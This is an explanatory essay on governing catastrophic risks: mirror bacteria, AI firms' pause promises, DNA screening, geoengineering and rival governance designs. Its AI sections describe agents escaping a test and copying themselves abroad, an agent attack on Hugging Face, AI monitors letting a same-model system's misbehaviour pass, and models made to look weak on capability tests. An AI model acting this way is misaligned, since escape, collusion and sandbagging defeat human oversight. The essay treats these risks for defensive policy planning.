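Scientists would give up unusually little by not making mirror bacteria. No company sells them, and chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without building a living cell. Deciding which earlier steps to restrict is harder. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists produce those medicines but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some biochemists worry that broad limits would hold back useful work to prevent an organism that may never be possible. Scientists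 who want a ban cannot test their fears by making a mirror bacterium, so their case rests on what people know about ordinary bacteria.

AI researchers have had less success. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. No leading company did so. Unlike the biologists of 1974, these companies already had customers, investors and close competitors.

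### Promises from AI companies

Later that year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It still promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

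Other promises have proved fragile. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones.

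Critics reject Anthropic's reasoning. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

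Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals caught up within months, but that was already true in 2023, when it promised to pause. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause if its main rivals did the same, which would have let it continue while they refused. Amodei now wants a law instead.

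On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough for the next stage. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A shared limit answers the objection that stopping alone only helps competitors, if all the important competitors join.

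The companies would need a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If the probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4, so a lower number means a better model. Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute and track its gradual change from one model to the next.

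Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

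Manipulation is a particular problem because companies under a limit would want their models to look weak. Making a model do worse on one test is easier than making it do better, as ordinary benchmarks require. Outside testers would therefore need access to the models and a range of practical tasks, especially in areas such as hacking and AI research.

It is too early to know whether other companies will accept shared limits. Chinese developers, whose best open models are only some months behind, would have to join, or the limits would soon have little effect. Any member could also leave as easily as Anthropic changed its policy in February, unless leaving carried a penalty. Nuclear operators faced losing their insurance if they left INPO, but no insurer has that kind of leverage over AI companies.

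## How can the three levels be combined?

A company can switch off its own AI model in minutes, but it can also leave a voluntary agreement. A government can compel that company but not a rival abroad, and an international body that might bind both usually needs years to agree on rules. Each level can make up for some of the others' weaknesses, as long as they do not all fail together.

### Three layers of defence

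Engineers protect dangerous plants with defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection, so that one failure is not fatal. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to humanity as a whole. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts. Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the probability is

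p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Halving c, g or e halves p. Suppose c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent, which makes p 0.1 per cent. Cutting c by five percentage points halves the risk, while cutting g by five points lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for the probability they can halve the most times. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there is little anyone could do to keep the damage from spreading, so they would spend on deflection and on securing food supplies. For most dangers, the cheap improvements to any one level soon run out, and a large enough budget should cover all three.

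The layers protect people much less well if they can fail for the same reason. Three independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now add a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that disables all three at once. In the other 99 per cent of cases the layers fail independently, so the total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

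That is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as much. An inspector who tested each layer separately would hardly notice the difference, because each would fail 10.9 per cent of the time instead of 10. Multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.13 per cent, less than an eighth of the real risk. But once two layers have failed, the third fails 55 per cent of the time, because half of all double failures come from the common cause.

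A fourth layer as good as the others would lower the total only from 1.1 to about 1.0 per cent. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would lower it to 0.6 per cent. Designers should therefore find out what the existing layers share before they add another.

Sometimes the connection is a piece of equipment, like the computer that sent the same false data to several American command centres in 1979. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plans for a power cut on computers. Other connections are harder to foresee. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. After a bomb attack at another airport, controllers had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, and crews had to taxi along the runway.

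Companies, governments and international bodies can also share a weakness, especially if they depend on the same country. In 2025 the US government set aside its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and closed its aid agency, and in January 2026 it left WHO. Within about a year, one government's decisions had weakened protection against pandemics at home, in poorer countries and at the UN.

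### A suspicious DNA order

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA online from companies that make and ship it. Suppose an order matches part of a dangerous virus. The company's software flags the match, but the order may well be innocent, because people who develop vaccines and tests also need such material. An employee therefore holds the order while checking who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

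The check may take days, but a weak suspicion is enough to justify it, because a lawful customer loses little by waiting and the company can still send the DNA afterwards. Nothing is spreading yet, so the check is one of the few defences against an engineered pathogen that does not have to be fast.

For a long time, American companies screened orders only if they chose to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the government's first voluntary guidance to 2010. The government later made screening a condition of federal research funding, until a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the rules, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

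The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how it will work in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and send orders above a minimum length to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Until now, the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, as CITI Program notes in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

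The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which can investigate the customer. Laboratories that buy a machine to make their own DNA will need one that only runs jobs authorised by a verified service. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

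NIST still has to standardise how quickly suppliers report a flagged order, and the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry out its role, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Also in that account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to take back old ones but doesn't require them to.

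The largest gap at the national level is that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that sell only to these buyers have little reason to pay for screening, and more careful companies have to compete with them. This helps explain why DNA manufacturers want a law. In June 2026 some of their leaders joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in an open letter asking for one, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier, and hopes the next Congress will pass it early in its term.

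No treaty requires any country to screen DNA orders. The International Organization for Standardization has published a standard, and IBBIS, a Geneva body, offers free screening software, but suppliers can ignore both. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could partly replace a treaty. A foreign supplier that has to screen to sell to American universities might find it simpler to screen every customer's orders.

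In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) define success by 2030 as more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep malicious buyers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Screening services therefore cannot be as open as tsunami centres, so outsiders will find it harder to judge how well the screening works.

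If a supplier in one country refuses an order, no international body is responsible for warning suppliers elsewhere. Interpol could pass on a warning, but only if a national police force asked it to. Border controls are a weak backup, at least in the United States. Agents there can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

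Once a pathogen is spreading, clinics and health ministries have to contain it, with help from WHO. Vaccines would arrive after about three months if manufacturers met the 100 Days Mission's target. Screening and medical tests both work less well on unfamiliar germs, as the laboratory in Bunia found. Broader tests would make the layers less alike, as would masks and cleaner indoor air, which work against any airborne germ. Gronvall considers screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

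### The first weeks of an AI emergency

In a hypothetical case, AI agents escape from a test at a company in California in December 2026 and copy themselves to computers in several countries. Existing rules and the July attack on Hugging Face suggest who would do what.

| Time | Companies | National governments | International contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Monitoring raises an alarm, and staff on duty stop the test | Probably unaware | None |
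| First day | Victims isolate their systems; cloud companies shut down infected machines | California must be told within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; cybersecurity agencies advise victims | Computer emergency teams exchange warnings |
| Days 2 to 15 | The developer traces the agents and repairs the flaws they used | Most reports to California and the EU fall due | Governments contact one another |
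| Later weeks | Outside investigators examine the records; other developers check their own models | Inquiries, lawsuits and new rules | AI testing institutes compare findings; the UN panel takes up the case in its yearly report |

Companies would have to do nearly everything on the first day. While the agents are still running only on the developer's machines, a single employee can stop them if the company has given that person the authority in advance. Once copies exist elsewhere, the developer cannot switch them off by itself. Cloud companies can shut down their own machines and network operators can block traffic, but somebody has to persuade each of them to do so.

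Probably no American official could order all network operators to act. A 1934 law gives the president emergency powers over communications, but no president has used them against anything like this. Computer emergency teams can warn and advise operators but usually cannot give them orders. The first team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, weeks after a worm disrupted the early internet, and national teams now exchange warnings within hours.

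The largest cloud companies could close part of this gap by agreeing beforehand to disconnect machines at the request of a named public agency. The agency would need someone on duty at night who can judge whether a request is warranted. A hospital might depend on a machine that is disconnected by mistake, so each disconnection should end after a few hours unless the agency renews it. A duty to call that agency immediately, like the one for nuclear plants, would give it information to act on.

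Governments would also need to talk to one another on the first day, mainly to prevent a mistaken reprisal. Hugging Face announced the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a military network instead, the country under attack might have suspected a rival state. A hotline would help, provided that the company responsible for the agents had already told its own government.

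Several of these defences could fail together. Companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If both are versions of the same model, they may share a flaw, or the monitor may let the other's misbehaviour pass. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, as would simple limits on what an agent can connect to. Responders also communicate over the networks that agents may be attacking, so they need telephone numbers on paper and a way to reach one another that doesn't depend on those networks.

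The resilience layer would depend on hospitals, banks and power companies being able to work for some days without the affected systems. In the worst case, it might fail completely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could anticipate and counter people's plans to survive. The case for spending on prevention is therefore stronger for AI than for dangers that cannot do this.

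### Who would decide to cool the planet?

Solar geoengineering would leave institutions far more time to react. In 2022 the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. After the press reported it, Mexico said it would ban such experiments. Larger companies have since entered the field, including Stardust, which has raised tens of millions of dollars to develop its own reflective particles. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders.

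A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take millions of tonnes of material a year and a fleet of specially built aircraft flying for decades. Satellites would detect this, and a company could hardly continue if the governments whose airports it used objected. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard University, 2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. A large country, perhaps supplied by a company, is a more plausible candidate.

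That country could start to lower temperatures within months (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*). But the cooling would be uneven, and climate models disagree about whether rainfall in some regions would increase or decrease. A neighbour that suffered a drought the next year could blame the programme, and scientists probably couldn't determine quickly whether the programme was the cause.

No international body has the authority to approve a programme, set the temperature or settle such a dispute. Governments could not even agree on an expert study when Switzerland proposed one. *Who decides?* (2026), from ARIA, a British research agency with a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling, describes two studies of how negotiations might go. In these studies, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to matter more than the climate, and scientific experts were often overlooked. The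 Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that led the studies, has also written four scenarios for 2036 in *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), so that policymakers can test possible arrangements before they need them.

Some lawyers would rather rule the technology out. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) finds that international law weighs against using it. Not using it would remove the danger of a sudden stop. But a deciding body would still be needed, because a government whose people were dying in heatwaves might go ahead anyway, and somebody would have to respond.

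A sudden stop is dangerous because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Suppose a programme is holding back 1 °C of warming when it ends. Climate models suggest most of this warming would return within a decade or so, on top of the quarter of a degree per decade already under way. The planet would then warm four or five times as fast as it does today, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

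If the flights stopped, there would be several months to resume them, because particles already in the air would continue to cool the planet. Spare aircraft in several countries would protect well against an accident, a change of government or an attack on one airbase. They would help much less in a world war or a severe pandemic, which could ground every fleet at once. The survivors would then face rapid warming as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

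At the national level, governments control their own airspace, and the US states of Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. But no country has a duty to take over a programme that another abandons. Countries that wanted to start one would first have to agree on who must take over if one of them quit, and on a schedule for ending the cooling gradually, because they would have much less bargaining power over each other once the planet depended on the programme.

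### Three rival designs

Filling these gaps one by one does not settle who should hold power overall. Some researchers want a much stronger central authority, some want many independent ones, and others would put less effort into controlling dangerous technology and more into withstanding the harm it causes.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues for a stronger centre. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom argues that cities could not have survived if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

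Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

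A short calculation shows why he worries about very small groups. If n people could each cause a catastrophe, and each does so in a given year with probability q, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 10,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, the chance is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. With a million such people, it is 63 per cent in the first year. Deterrence and better mental health care might lower q, but they could hardly offset a technology that made n a hundred times as large.

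Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger global governance and preventive policing. In the extreme case, this means watching everybody in real time, possibly before the dangerous technology exists. He also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. The American policy of 2026 is a milder version, since laboratories may still own a synthesis machine but need authorisation for each job.

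The urn may be a misleading picture of invention, because researchers can sometimes see where a line of work leads and stop, as biologists are trying to do with mirror bacteria. But stopping works only if every group capable of doing the work holds back.

The main ideas for the second design come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed, often for centuries, without a central authority. In the 1970s she and her colleagues also compared American police forces. Small and medium-sized forces patrolled at least as well as large ones, but larger agencies were better suited to running crime laboratories. She concluded that each task has its own best scale, and that overlapping authorities, an arrangement she called polycentric, can serve people better than a single authority.

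In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued that cities, companies and countries should act without waiting for a global treaty. They would try different methods, watch one another and copy what worked. She admitted that some would leave the effort to others and that polluters might move to places with weaker rules.

Ostrom's approach suits outbreak detection, where a laboratory in one country can catch what another has missed. It works less well for a harm that leaves no second chance. In the communities she studied, people who broke a rule usually received a small penalty first and a larger one if they did it again. Such penalties teach people to cooperate, but they work only if everyone survives the first offence. Several centres also cannot each choose their own temperature for the planet. They could share out the monitoring, the research and the spare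 aircraft, but they would still have to agree on how much to cool it.

A third design comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI, and argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things worse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, but email filters and browsers can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

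*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their restatement for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls restricting access to powerful AI brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In terms of the layer calculation, all the protections that assume nobody dangerous has the model fail together when the model leaks. As the blogger Downes summarises their case, extraordinary interventions also restrict people who have not caused the harm, for harms that have not happened, and bypass the normal process of government.

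The main objection to resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss themselves, is that it requires far more people to act. A government can regulate five AI companies much more easily than it can improve security at every hospital and waterworks. They reply that governments that neglect this work will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. That may be true, but the history of outbreak preparedness is discouraging, since donors cut health aid only a few years after COVID-19 had shown why it was needed.

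### Where they part

The three designs differ in their answers to three factual questions. Ostrom did not write about engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so her column is an extrapolation from her reasoning.

| Question | Bostrom | Ostrom | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one small group cause a catastrophe? | Quite possibly, with future technology | Less often than many people acting together | Rarely, if defences are widespread |
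| Will there be warnings first? | People cannot count on it | Usually, and each centre learns from the others | Usually, because AI spreads gradually |
| Is concentrated power the greater danger? | Not if devastation is the alternative | Often, because central errors affect everyone | Yes, in the case of AI |

A small group is most dangerous with engineered pathogens, which spread by themselves after one release. That is a good reason to strictly control the few points everyone has to pass through, such as DNA suppliers. By contrast, no small group could keep a solar geoengineering programme going against the will of governments. With AI, much depends on how quickly dangerous abilities reach ordinary users. If training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, restrictions on the newest models will give us a few years to strengthen defences before we have to rely on them.

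The disagreement about warnings is sharpest over AI. In a World Bank talk that shares its title with the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, because businesses and public services adopt new tools slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still partly agrees with Narayanan about policy, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

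The attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on slow adoption. OpenAI's agents needed only a connection to the victim's machines to break in, so no business had to adopt anything first. The attack was also a warning, but we can't conclude from one such case that a worse failure would also begin small.

Concentrating power would carry much higher stakes in Bostrom's extreme case than in an ordinary state of emergency. People can vote out or overthrow a national government, and those it persecutes can sometimes flee abroad. A world authority that watched everyone could prevent all of this, so if it became tyrannical, it might stay in power indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. It would also be a common-cause failure affecting every layer of protection, because the same authority would run them all.

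A narrow power is much less dangerous. An agency that can hold a DNA order, or halt one company's training run for a few days, does not need to watch the whole population, and a court can review what it does. Such powers would cover the points where a small group is most likely to need outside help, though they would not stop every black ball Bostrom imagines. A government could grant them without first deciding whether his hypothesis is true.
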